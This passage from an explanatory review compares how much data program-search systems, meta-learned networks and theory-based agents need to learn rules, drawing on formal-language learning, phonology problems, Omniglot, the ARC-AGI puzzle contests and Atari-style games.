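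A few strings are enough because each one is strong evidence. A rival program that produces strings of the same lengths but chooses every letter by a fair coin flip gives aabb only 1/16 of the probability that the right program does. The five strings ab, aabb, ab, aaabbb and aabb have 18 letters in total, so the right program makes them 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as probable as the rival does. That is enough to offset the penalty for being 18 bits longer than the rival.

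Yang and Piantadosi also had to make the search practical. A program that produces a, aa and aaa is close to one that produces ab, aab and aaab, but a strict test would give it no credit. They therefore scored programs as though the ends of strings might be garbled, so that a partly correct program gets a partial score. This lets the search improve gradually, which it can't do with parity.

The program learner was tested on 56 formal languages and often needed fewer than ten strings. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ it was nearly perfect after about ten, while memorising the strings takes around 100,000 to reach a similar score. A simplified English grammar, with parts of speech in place of words, took a few hundred. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) trained an ordinary network on the same 56 languages, and the network needed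 about ten times as many examples as the program learner to reach the same score.

That score has a weakness, because it depends on only the 25 most frequent strings. A trigram model, which predicts each symbol from the previous two, also does well on several of the languages. The learner failed on some languages, including one that contains every string with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order. That language is easy to describe in English but awkward to express with the operations supplied. The search took between one minute and seven days per language, and McCoy and Griffiths judge that it could not feasibly handle a corpus of millions of words.

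### Sound rules from textbook problems

*Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (Ellis, Albright and colleagues, 2022) moved from artificial languages to real ones. It used 70 problems from phonology textbooks, each with at most a few hundred words, covering 58 languages. The system receives words with their meanings and has to work out the stems, prefixes and suffixes, as well as the rules that change their pronunciation.

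In Serbo-Croatian, for example, adjectives add -a to form the feminine. The masculine of "clear" is *yasan* and the feminine is *yasna*. If the stem were *yasan*, the feminine would be *yasana*, so the stem must be *yasn*, with a rule that inserts an *a* between two consonants at the end of a word. The same rule covers other words, so the learner doesn't have to store both forms of each one.

The designers built a good deal of linguistics into the system. Each sound is a list of features, such as whether it is nasal, and a rule changes sounds with certain features when they are next to sounds with certain other features. The system looks for the shortest set of rules and stems that reproduces every word exactly. It starts with a small set, finds a word that the rules get wrong, searches all the small changes that would fix it, and repeats.

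The new system found all the correct stems and affixes in 60 per cent of the problems and most of them in 79 per cent. It took 3.6 hours on average, while SyPhon, an earlier rule learner, took minutes but failed on 76 per cent of the problems. Both systems are rule learners, so this comparison doesn't measure how much data they save relative to deep learning.

The result depends on the supplied knowledge. Replacing the features from the later chapters of a textbook with simpler ones from its first half lowered the scores. When Ellis and colleagues removed features altogether, along with the notation for rules that act at a distance, the system could solve only the simplest problems. It could also add to the knowledge it was given. It used 30 of the problems to extract rule patterns that recur across languages, and with these it solved on average 31 per cent more of each of the hardest problems.

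### Equations from measurements

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Yang and Piantadosi cite two examples of it as forerunners of their own method, the 1981 program BACON.5 and Schmidt and Lipson's 2009 work on extracting natural laws from experimental data. The formulas are built from arithmetic operations and variables, and a penalty on length keeps the search from fitting noise.

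Kepler's third law shows how few measurements it can take to find a formula. Suppose we measure a planet's distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance and its orbital period in years, and allow only formulas in which the period is the distance raised to some power *p*. Mercury's distance is 0.387 and its period is 0.241, so *p* = ln 0.241 / ln 0.387, which is 1.50. An error of up to 5 per cent in the period would still put *p* between 1.45 and 1.55, and the only fraction in that range with a denominator of five or less is 3/2. With *p* = 3/2, the formula correctly gives a period of 11.9 years for Jupiter, whose distance is 5.20.

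One noisy measurement was enough here because we had already chosen the right two quantities and the right kind of formula. A scientist who doesn't know the law has to consider many quantities and kinds of formula, and with noisy data, many wrong formulas will fit about equally well.

### Neural networks catch up on Omniglot

Neural networks improved quickly on Omniglot after 2015, but much of the progress was on easier versions of the test. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (*The Omniglot challenge*, 2019) point out that many researchers mixed characters from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart, and added rotated characters to the background set as if they were new ones. When they retrained one of the leading methods, prototypical networks, under the original rules, its error rate rose from 4.0 to 13.7 per cent, which was no better than that of the simple network of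 2015.

Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, then beat BPL under the original rules with AttentiveMatcher, a network that compares each part of one image with each part of another. Its error rate was 2.5 per cent. It made no errors when it could also use the fact that each new drawing belonged to a different character, information BPL had not been given.

The table shows error rates on the original 20-character test. The last column adds rotated copies of the characters to the five background alphabets.

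| Learner | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets | 5 alphabets plus rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | not tested | not tested |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | not tested |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | not tested |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | not tested |
| AttentiveMatcher | 2.5% | 21.0% | 4.9% |

BPL loses its advantage when the network trains on 30 alphabets. With five, the advantage is still large unless the network also trains on the rotated characters, which take almost no effort to produce. Rotated characters add no information about how people write, but they give the network more training in comparing shapes. So, at least for classification, a simple design choice by the researchers gave the network most of the benefit that BPL got from its model of handwriting.

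BPL's remaining advantage may come from its access to pen recordings, since most networks learned from images only. When Polis and Ilin gave their network the pen's coordinates instead of images, its errors rose to 14.5 per cent with 30 alphabets and 55.3 per cent with five. The recordings seem to help only a learner that already has a suitable way of handling them. Polis and Ilin suggest that their image network did better because its convolutional layers recognise a shape wherever it appears.

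Drawing new characters took longer, and in 2019 Lake and colleagues still considered inventing characters in the style of a given alphabet a wide-open problem for deep networks. *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020) compares three neural models with different amounts of built-in structure. The model with the strongest compositional structure generalised best and drew the most convincing characters, while generic networks copied their training examples more closely.

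### Teaching a network to recombine

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot systematically understand new combinations of familiar parts. Lake and Baroni responded in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) with a training method called *meta-learning for compositionality*. Meta-learning trains a system on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning the next one.

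Freethink's *Breakthrough AI learns language with "human-like" efficiency* describes a typical task. The network sees what "jump", "jump twice", "hop", "hop twice" and "skip" mean, and must then respond correctly to "skip twice". After practising on thousands of such tasks, it handles new combinations in tasks it has not seen before. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* reports a similar result with pairs of colours and animals. A network that had practised on a range of related tasks could work out the rule from a few pairs and apply it to new ones.

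These results are good evidence that a network can behave compositionally. They are weaker evidence that networks need little data, because the network learns a new task from a few examples only after practicing on thousands of other tasks. People designed those practice tasks so that recombining the parts was always the right approach.

### Putting a written prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to transfer a prior they had written down explicitly. They defined a probability distribution over formal languages built from operations such as joining, choosing and repeating. Languages with short definitions were more likely. They then sampled 25,000 languages from this distribution.

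For each language, they copied the network, trained the copy on between 10 and 200 strings, and tested it on 1,000 more. They used the copy's mistakes to adjust the original network's starting weights, so that the next copy would learn faster. In all, the network processed about 28 million generated strings before its first real test, and only the starting weights carried over from this training.

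The resulting network learned the 56 test languages from about as few examples as Yang and Piantadosi's program learner. It took at most five minutes per language, while the program learner took up to seven days. An identical network with random starting weights needed ten times the data. When McCoy and Griffiths left repetition out of the practice languages, the network did much worse on test languages that required it, so the content of the written prior mattered.

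The benefit was much smaller on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children. *Perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, was 19.66 with the transferred prior and 19.75 without it. The prior helped more in some runs with less text, and it made the network better at handling deeply nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". But a preference for simple artificial languages is evidently only a small part of what a model must learn about English.

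Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, dispute that the network acquired a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout, while this network starts from good weights and stops training early. When Tarshish and colleagues trained one of the published networks for longer, its errors on new strings rose, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training. Good starting weights still count as a prior in a broader sense, but further training gradually erases it.

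They also tested whether the network had learned to count. After training on 1,000 strings of aⁿbⁿ, the longest with *n* = 16, it scored perfectly on the 25 most frequent strings. It placed the end of the string correctly up to *n* = 38 but failed at every larger value they tried, up to 1,000. Training on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to *n* = 45. The program that Yang and Piantadosi's learner found is correct for every *n*.

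In the language as they sampled it, a string with *n* above 38 appears about once in five million, so the network's failure would rarely matter there, though it matters a great deal if the aim was to learn the rule. In their survey of compositional learning, Sinha and colleagues distinguish the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways from the ability to handle longer sequences, since a system can have the first without the second. Well and colleagues cite Lake and Baroni's results as further evidence that meta-learned networks tend to have trouble with length.

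### Prior, machinery or curriculum?

McCoy and Griffiths' comparison is the clearest evidence that the prior matters more than the learning mechanism. Their two networks had the same design and training procedure, and different starting weights accounted for nearly all of the tenfold difference in how much data they needed. Gradient descent can therefore learn a new rule from a few examples if it starts from the right weights. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) reports that the method also works for learning concepts from a few examples.

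Getting the network to that starting point took careful design. McCoy and Griffiths could not reuse Yang and Piantadosi's operations as they were, because 94.4 per cent of the languages they sampled that way contained only one string, so they had to invent operations that produced more varied training material. Training a network on all 25,000 languages at once, as in ordinary pretraining, worked substantially worse than the repeated cycle of copying and testing.

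The curriculum may not need to be large, though. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that practice on one well-chosen formal language can help as much as practice on 5,000. They argue that the network learns particular mechanisms, such as a counter, and reuses them on later tasks, rather than learning a general preference for simple rules. On this view, meta-learning builds something like DreamCoder's library, but with functions that nobody can read and that work only approximately.

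In these experiments, most of the reduction in task data came from the prior, and a network could learn enough of it to match a program on ordinary cases. Programs still did better on cases far outside the examples, while networks did better on problems too large to search. People supplied the prior in each case, either as a language in which to search for programs or as tasks to practise on.

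## What do the ARC puzzles show about learning a rule from a few examples?

A programmer who knows that a test will consist of formal languages or handwritten characters can choose operations that suit them. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a collection of puzzles that are hard to prepare for in this way. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has a different rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it. A harder collection, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Program-search systems, neural networks and combinations of the two have all competed on these puzzles.

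### A worked puzzle

Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that each ARC puzzle consists of two to six pairs of before-and-after grids and one or more test grids. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to the test grids. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement, and same versus different.

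Here is a small invented puzzle in this format. Digits stand for colours, and 0 is the background.

```
             Input          Output

Example 1    2 2 0 0 0      2 2 0 0 0
             2 0 0 3 0      2 0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 3 0      0 0 0 0 0

Example 2    4 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 5 5      0 0 0 5 5
             0 0 0 5 5      0 0 0 5 5

Test         6 6 6 0 0      ?
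             0 0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 7 7
             0 0 0 7 7
```

Many rules fit the first example, including "erase colour 3", "keep the object in the top left corner" and "keep the object with the most cells". The second example rules out the first two, since erasing colour 3 would leave the grid unchanged and keeping the top left object would keep the 4. The third rule fits both examples, but so does "keep the widest object". On the test grid, the block of 7s has the most cells and the bar of 6s is the widest, so these two rules give different answers. A solver can choose between them only by using a prior. The contests accept two attempts at each test grid, so a solver could submit both answers.

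A few examples can fit more than one rule. When Nguyen and Trinh (2026) generated training puzzles for *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, they therefore accepted a puzzle only if each of the closest rival rules they checked gave a wrong output on at least two of its six pairs. Programs in their first puzzle language pick out one object by a measurement such as its size, change its shape and redraw it. The language contains 129,600 programs, so about 17 bits identify one, and a few examples can easily supply that much information if the language contains the rule. For ARC puzzles, nobody knows in advance which small language contains the rule.

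ARC-AGI-2 made searching harder. According to Case and Danger, its designers removed puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules. If the language has 100 operations, there are a million possible sequences for a rule that takes three of them, and a trillion for a combination of two such rules. Combining rules is much less of an obstacle for people. Most can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

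### From program search to test-time training

The first large contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that most of the best entries of that period used program search, and that scores then rose slowly for several years.

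The ARChitects team won the 2024 contest with a neural network that scored 53.5 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write grids as text. They then trained it again on each new puzzle before it answered, using the few demonstrations as a small training set. This method is called *test-time training*.

In a common version, the system hides the output of one demonstration at a time and trains the network to predict it from the others. Three demonstrations therefore give three practice problems. Rotating and reflecting the whole puzzle gives eight versions of each problem, or 24 in all, and swapping the colours gives many more. The network trains briefly on these, then predicts the output for the test grid. Nguyen and Trinh credit Akyürek and colleagues with showing that such training improves accuracy on ARC.

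To choose an answer, the ARChitects' system found every output grid whose probability was above a threshold, then compared these candidates under several rotations and recolourings of the puzzle. It multiplied each candidate's probabilities from the different views, which favours candidates that are fairly likely in all of them. For example, a candidate with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 in three views scores 0.03, while one with 0.4 in each scores 0.064 and is chosen instead.

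Test-time training lets a network learn a rule from a few demonstrations by gradient descent, which many people thought impossible with so little data. But the network starts with weights from earlier training, which for the ARChitects' model included a great deal of text and other ARC puzzles. The 2020 program searcher needed no training data, but its author had to choose the operations.

The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, and scores fell. NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won with 24.03 per cent on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says its entry extended the ARChitects' 2024 system and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh put NVARC's training set at 3.26 million samples, including altered copies. The ARChitects came second with 16.53 per cent, using a new network that filled in a grid and revised it repeatedly.

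### The 2026 winner and a documented rival

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2026. The researcher Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 per cent. The team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (APA-OTS, 2026), states that the system used open-source AI and inferred each rule from a few examples without internet access. This could describe a language model, a program searcher or a combination. A neural component is plausible because the organisation behind the entry also develops open language models. Faisal attributes the year's overall progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but does not link either to Chen's system. The result is therefore good evidence that an offline system can learn these rules, but not that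 either designed systems or neural networks are better at it.

Nguyen and Trinh's entry scored much lower, but they report 189 runs on the hidden puzzles and separate the effect of training data from that of other changes. They tried three open models. Each contest entry gets twelve hours on four graphics processors, with 24 gigabytes of memory each, to attempt 240 hidden puzzles.

One study compared real and synthetic puzzles as training data for NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model. The released model averaged 28.96 per cent on the 120 semi-private puzzles. Further training on 1,920 records of real puzzles raised this to 31.72 per cent, and better use of the processors raised it to 33.06 per cent. None of the versions trained on synthetic puzzles improved on the version trained on real ones, although the largest synthetic set contained 95,993 puzzles.

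This is some evidence that choosing examples well matters more than having many. However, NVARC's model had already been trained on millions of synthetic samples, so the experiment tests only whether adding more helps. The new puzzles also differed from ARC-AGI-2 in obvious ways. For example, the output had the same dimensions as the input in about 10 per cent of the synthetic pairs, compared with about 70 per cent in the public evaluation puzzles.

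Their second model, Qwen3.8-27B, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Its score rose from 26.81 to 44.03 per cent. Some of the gain came from training it on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but most came from changes in how they ran it. They limited the length of each chain, gave every test grid a long first attempt, and had the model write a Python program that they checked against the demonstrations. More computing time can also raise the score without further training. In tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest, the original model scored 22.8 per cent at a low reasoning setting and 42.4 per cent at a very high one, with the same task data and pretraining data.

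Nguyen and Trinh's best score, 56.67 per cent, came from a larger model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active at a time. They removed less useful parts of the network to free memory and gave the model a tool for checking programs. Pretraining, extra computation and a symbolic check all contributed to the score.

Large general-purpose models have also caught up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Such models no longer need more examples of a task than people do, though they still need more pretraining data.

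### Networks that learn only from puzzles

Several researchers have trained networks on ARC puzzles without pretraining on text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde argues that anyone interested in data efficiency should leave out language models and methods that use large amounts of synthetic data or rely on human-written assumptions. He trained a small transformer from random weights on the training puzzles and the demonstrations from the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles after an hour and a half on one graphics card.

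The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 contest's best-paper prize, has 7 million parameters and improves a draft answer by applying the same small network repeatedly. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter transformer that did much better. The researchers had planned to use evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate answers and keeps the better ones, with a trained network to score them. The search was disappointing, but the network they had built to propose candidates solved most of the puzzles directly. Its input included the two-dimensional position of each cell and a demonstration, and its training data included altered copies of the training puzzles. Training and answering took a little over four hours on one processor.

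CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), uses much less data than any of these. It starts a new network with 76,000 random weights for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone, using no others from the official training set or elsewhere.

The network is trained to compress the puzzle by reproducing the known grids from a compact internal code. Gradient descent reduces the total *description length*, which is roughly the number of bits in the code plus the number needed to correct the network's mistakes. A 10-by-10 grid takes 332 bits if every colour is equally likely in every cell. If the network has learned to give the correct colour a probability of 0.99 in each cell, corrections take only about 1.5 bits. The shortest description of several grids usually relies on what they have in common. The network also fills in the missing test output, which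 training never scores, and this becomes the answer.

CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, about the same score as the 2020 program searcher, though on a different set of puzzles. This shows that gradient descent can sometimes find a rule from only the demonstrations and the test grid. But CompressARC also relies on a good deal of hand design. Liao and Gu built the network to treat colours as interchangeable and to handle rotated and reflected grids alike, so it does not have to learn these facts from examples.

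| Network | Parameters | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle it is solving | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | Small | ARC training and evaluation puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | ARC puzzles | 76% | 17% |

On ARC-AGI-1, training on other puzzles clearly helps. A network can learn what an object or a reflection is from the training set, and then only has to work out how the new puzzle uses it. The table does not measure this effect exactly, because the four systems differ in more than their data. For example, Vakde and Cognizant both started from random weights and used the ARC puzzles, but their scores differ by 32 points, presumably because their networks differ in size and design and they used altered copies differently.

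Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were much lower, possibly because a network can learn single concepts from a thousand puzzles more easily than it can learn to combine them. But networks without text pretraining have kept improving on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard in 2026. NVARC's pretrained model scored 27.64 per cent on hidden puzzles in 2025. A model trained from scratch has had no earlier training on text, but it may still have trained on millions of synthetic puzzles, so the 35.69 per cent score doesn't show that the model used little data.

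### A program searcher without a network

Case and Danger built AlexNot to see how far a system could get without a neural network. Like CompressARC, it tries to compress the demonstrations, but it represents the rule as readable code and finds it by evolutionary search. The search uses hand-written pattern detectors, based on the ideas that ARC assumes everyone has, to propose changes to the code.

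AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles (13.33 per cent). Each puzzle took 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. NVARC's winning entry cost about $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much.

AlexNot did better on ARC-AGI-2 than three of the networks in the table (CompressARC, Vakde's transformer and the Tiny Recursive Model) and somewhat worse than Cognizant's. So a program searcher that needed no training puzzles was competitive with other systems that had no pretraining on text. This supports the claim that hand-written structure can replace data. But it replaced only a modest amount, since the searcher still failed on six out of seven puzzles.

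Case and Danger compare AlexNot's result with the top three scores on the private set in 2025, which were between 12.64 and 24.03 per cent. But AlexNot's score is on public puzzles, and reading those can influence which detectors a designer chooses to build, even if the designer writes none for a particular puzzle. The comparison would be fairer if AlexNot's score came from the private set too.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's network. AlexNot finished all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, which left nearly the whole twelve hours for the network. Together they scored 31.53 per cent on the Kaggle leaderboard, which Case and Danger take as evidence that a mixture beats either method alone. However, Nguyen and Trinh found that NVARC's model by itself averaged 28.96 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points across identical runs. The combined system beat that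 average by only 2.6 points, or about three puzzles out of 120, so one lucky run of the network could account for a good part of the difference.

### Writing the rule or drawing the answer

A solver can write down a rule and then apply it, which ARC researchers call *induction*, or it can produce the test output without writing down a rule, which they call *transduction*. AlexNot uses induction, and the ARChitects' system uses transduction. Their scores are weak evidence about which approach is better, because the two systems also differ in size, training and computation.

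Li and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They had a language model produce many variations of puzzle programs written by people, then trained two networks of the same kind on the resulting puzzles. One learned to write a Python program for the rule, and the other learned to write the output grid directly.

The two versions solved different puzzles. The program writer was better at exact calculations and at combining several concepts, while the direct version was better at fuzzier judgements about shapes and patterns. In the invented puzzle above, counting the cells of each object is easy for a program. If the rule were to complete a roughly symmetrical drawing with gaps in it, a programmer would have to define "roughly symmetrical", but a network might fill the gaps correctly without a definition. Li and colleagues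 solved more puzzles by combining the two versions than with either alone.

This comparison is the best evidence from ARC about what programs contribute, because both versions used the same network design and learned from the same large set of synthetic puzzles. Writing the rule as code changed which puzzles the network could solve, but with the same training set for both versions, the comparison does not show that programs need less data.

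Programs have a practical advantage when examples are scarce, because the solver can test them on the demonstrations. Nguyen and Trinh describe how Ryan Greenblatt used the language model GPT-4o to generate many Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced every demonstration. He scored about 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. A solver that draws the answer directly can't be checked this way, because it produces an answer only for the test grid. Passing doesn't prove that a program is right, since "keep the widest object" passes in the invented puzzle. But Nguyen and Trinh found that programs that passed were usually right on the test grid too.

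Later systems added more elaborate searches. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a program-writing system inspired by DreamCoder that scored 77.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Another system, which evolved instructions in plain English, scored 79.6 and 29.4 per cent. This suggests that a precise programming language is not essential when a strong language model can interpret the instructions, although the comparison was not controlled.

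The search itself can greatly affect accuracy. Imbue (2026), an AI company, ran an evolutionary search around the open-weight language model Kimi K2.5 and raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 12.1 to 34.0 per cent, at $2.67 per puzzle. With Gemini 3 Flash, the same method raised the score from 34.0 to 61.4 per cent. The models' pretraining and the demonstrations stayed the same, so the extra accuracy came from more computation and from how Imbue organised the search.

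### Data that the scores leave out

Much of the data behind a program searcher's ARC score reaches the program through its designer, and the score doesn't account for it. ARC-AGI-2 comes with 1,000 training puzzles and 120 public evaluation puzzles. A designer who reads them and then writes a function for extracting objects or extending lines is building what they learned from the puzzles into the program, even though the program itself has no training set. Nobody has measured how well a program searcher would do if its designer had seen only, say, 20 puzzles, which would be the closest equivalent to limiting a network's training set.

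Networks get similar help from altered copies of the puzzles. If the background colour stays fixed, there are 362,880 ways to rearrange the other nine colours. With the eight rotations and reflections, a single puzzle can have up to 2.9 million versions. These copies add the designer's knowledge that a puzzle remains valid when rotated, reflected or recoloured, but like the rotated characters in Omniglot, they add no new observations. AlexNot's designers wrote their knowledge into code, while Cognizant's put some of theirs into extra training examples.

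Synthetic puzzles can carry much more knowledge than altered copies, because someone has to decide what kinds of rules to include. Nguyen and Trinh produced their 12,000 rules with a hand-written language and no language model. Li and colleagues used a language model to vary their programs, so their puzzles also drew on that model's pretraining.

The meaning of a score also depends on which puzzles were used. Anyone can study or train on the public ones. The semi-private puzzles supply the live leaderboard during a contest, so teams can adjust their systems after seeing their scores. Scores on the private puzzles decide the prizes. NVARC scored 27.64 per cent on hidden puzzles during the 2025 contest and 24.03 per cent in the final ranking. Tuning could explain the gap, but so could chance, since a score near 24 per cent on a set of 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 4 points. Chance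 could also explain most of the small differences between systems on ARC-AGI-2, but not the jump from 24 to 91 per cent.

*ARC Prize 2025* warns of a kind of overfitting that depends on knowledge: a model can do well on private test puzzles it has never seen because its training covered this type of puzzle thoroughly. The Decoder similarly suggests that Anthropic could have used practice material aimed at the format of ARC-AGI-3, the newer interactive version. Such preparation is no problem for a user who wants puzzles solved, but it weakens the evidence that a model could learn equally fast in a domain for which nobody had prepared it.

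## Do agents with hand-built models of objects and causes learn games and robot tasks faster?

An ARC solver is given its examples in advance, but a game player or a robot has to collect its own by acting, so the amount of data it needs depends on how well it explores as well as on its prior. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and learns from rewards such as points or a win. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, and the early networks needed weeks of continuous play to learn games that people pick up in minutes. Some researchers have tried to speed up learning by giving the agent a model of objects and causes before it starts.

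### Working out the rules of a game

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) start from the observation that people come to a new game with intuitive theories about objects, physics and goals. They call their approach *theory-based reinforcement learning* and their agent EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent.

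EMPA describes each game in a simplified version of the Video Game Description Language, a small language for Atari-like games. A description has three parts:

- the kinds of object in the game, and whether each kind stays still, wanders, flies in a straight line, or chases or avoids something
- what happens when two kinds of object touch, chosen from 14 outcomes such as destroying, cloning or teleporting
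- how the player wins or loses, which always happens when the number of some kind of object reaches zero

With ten kinds of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions, so specifying one takes about 125 bits. EMPA can still find the right one quickly because it can work out each part separately. Watching a creature for a few steps is usually enough to tell whether it wanders or flies straight. EMPA also assumes that collisions between the same two kinds of object always have the same effect, so one collision nearly determines the rule for that pair, and ten kinds make only 45 pairs of different kinds.

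EMPA therefore explores by planning ways to cause collisions it has not yet seen. Suppose a game has a key and a door. EMPA walks to the door, finds that it blocks the way, then walks to the key and picks it up. Because it now carries something new, it goes back and tries the door again. An agent that moves at random might take thousands of steps to pick up the key and then reach the door.

EMPA plans by using the most probable description as a simulator and searching through simulated futures. Wins are too rare to guide this search, so EMPA also rewards partial progress. If the goal is to collect every diamond, it rewards collecting one and moving towards the nearest.

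Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games and compared it with 300 people, 20 for each game. They replaced all the pictures with plain coloured blocks so that nobody could recognise a key by its shape. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step. In *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so it scored at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. DDQN, a widely used deep agent, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won a third. Even if we count only the steps up to its second win, it scores 2/5 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times lower.

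EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than them on roughly two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People and EMPA touched deadly objects a few times before learning to avoid them, while DDQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times.

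This result depended on EMPA's exploration and its credit for partial progress as well as its language of rules. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced the exploration with random actions, or removed the credit for partial progress, EMPA failed about as many games as DDQN did. EMPA also needed a lot of computation to learn from so little experience, with up to 24 hours of computing time per game.

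### What EMPA knew in advance

EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their kinds, positions and collisions, instead of an image. Such a list would be hard to extract from ordinary video. EMPA is also given information about which object it controls, what that object can fire, and which objects are walls. DDQN had to learn all of this from images of 64 by 64 pixels. Tsividis and colleagues expect that EMPA could identify the walls and the object it controls on its own, but with more computation.

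A bigger advantage is that the games were written in the same language that EMPA uses for its hypotheses, so the true rules were nearly always among the possibilities it considered. This is the most favourable case for any prior. Of the 27 basic games, 17 came from an existing competition and the team designed the other ten. The remaining games were variants of these 27.

Some rules fall outside EMPA's assumptions. In one of the 90 games, the player wins by keeping citizens calm for 500 steps. EMPA cannot represent this rule exactly, but it can still win by avoiding every known way of losing. Random effects would cause more trouble, because when a collision has an unexpected effect, EMPA assumes that the effect depends on what the player is carrying and looks for the simplest such condition. If a chest contained treasure half the time at random, EMPA would look for a condition that does not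 exist. Tsividis and colleagues consider it an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that match its hypotheses less closely.

The comparison with DDQN also exaggerates the gap. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions. DDQN started out acting at random and became less random over its first 100,000 steps, so about 99 per cent of its first 1,000 actions were random. Shorter periods of random play gave worse results overall. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't regard such agents as serious models of human learning, and use them only to measure how much room there is for improvement.

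### Two hours of Atari

Deep reinforcement learning has become far more data-efficient since DDQN. Ye and colleagues (2021) note in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that DDQN's predecessor, DQN, trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 925 hours of play. They tested their own agent, EfficientZero, on the Atari 100k benchmark. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025), the benchmark has 26 games, each with the same limit of 100,000 steps, or two hours of play, that EfficientZero V2 had. At four frames per step, this is 1/500 of the experience DQN had.

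EfficientZero was the first agent to reach human-level performance within this limit. Like its successor V2, it plans inside a learned world model. It also trains the model to predict its own internal summary of the next frame, so it can learn even from the many frames in which the score does not change.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) achieved a similar result without a world model, also from two hours of play per game. Its agent, BBF, uses a larger network and trains repeatedly on its stored experience. Repeated training on a small sample can make a network overfit to its earliest experience, so BBF periodically resets part of its weights. None of these changes gives the network built-in knowledge of keys, doors or even objects in general.

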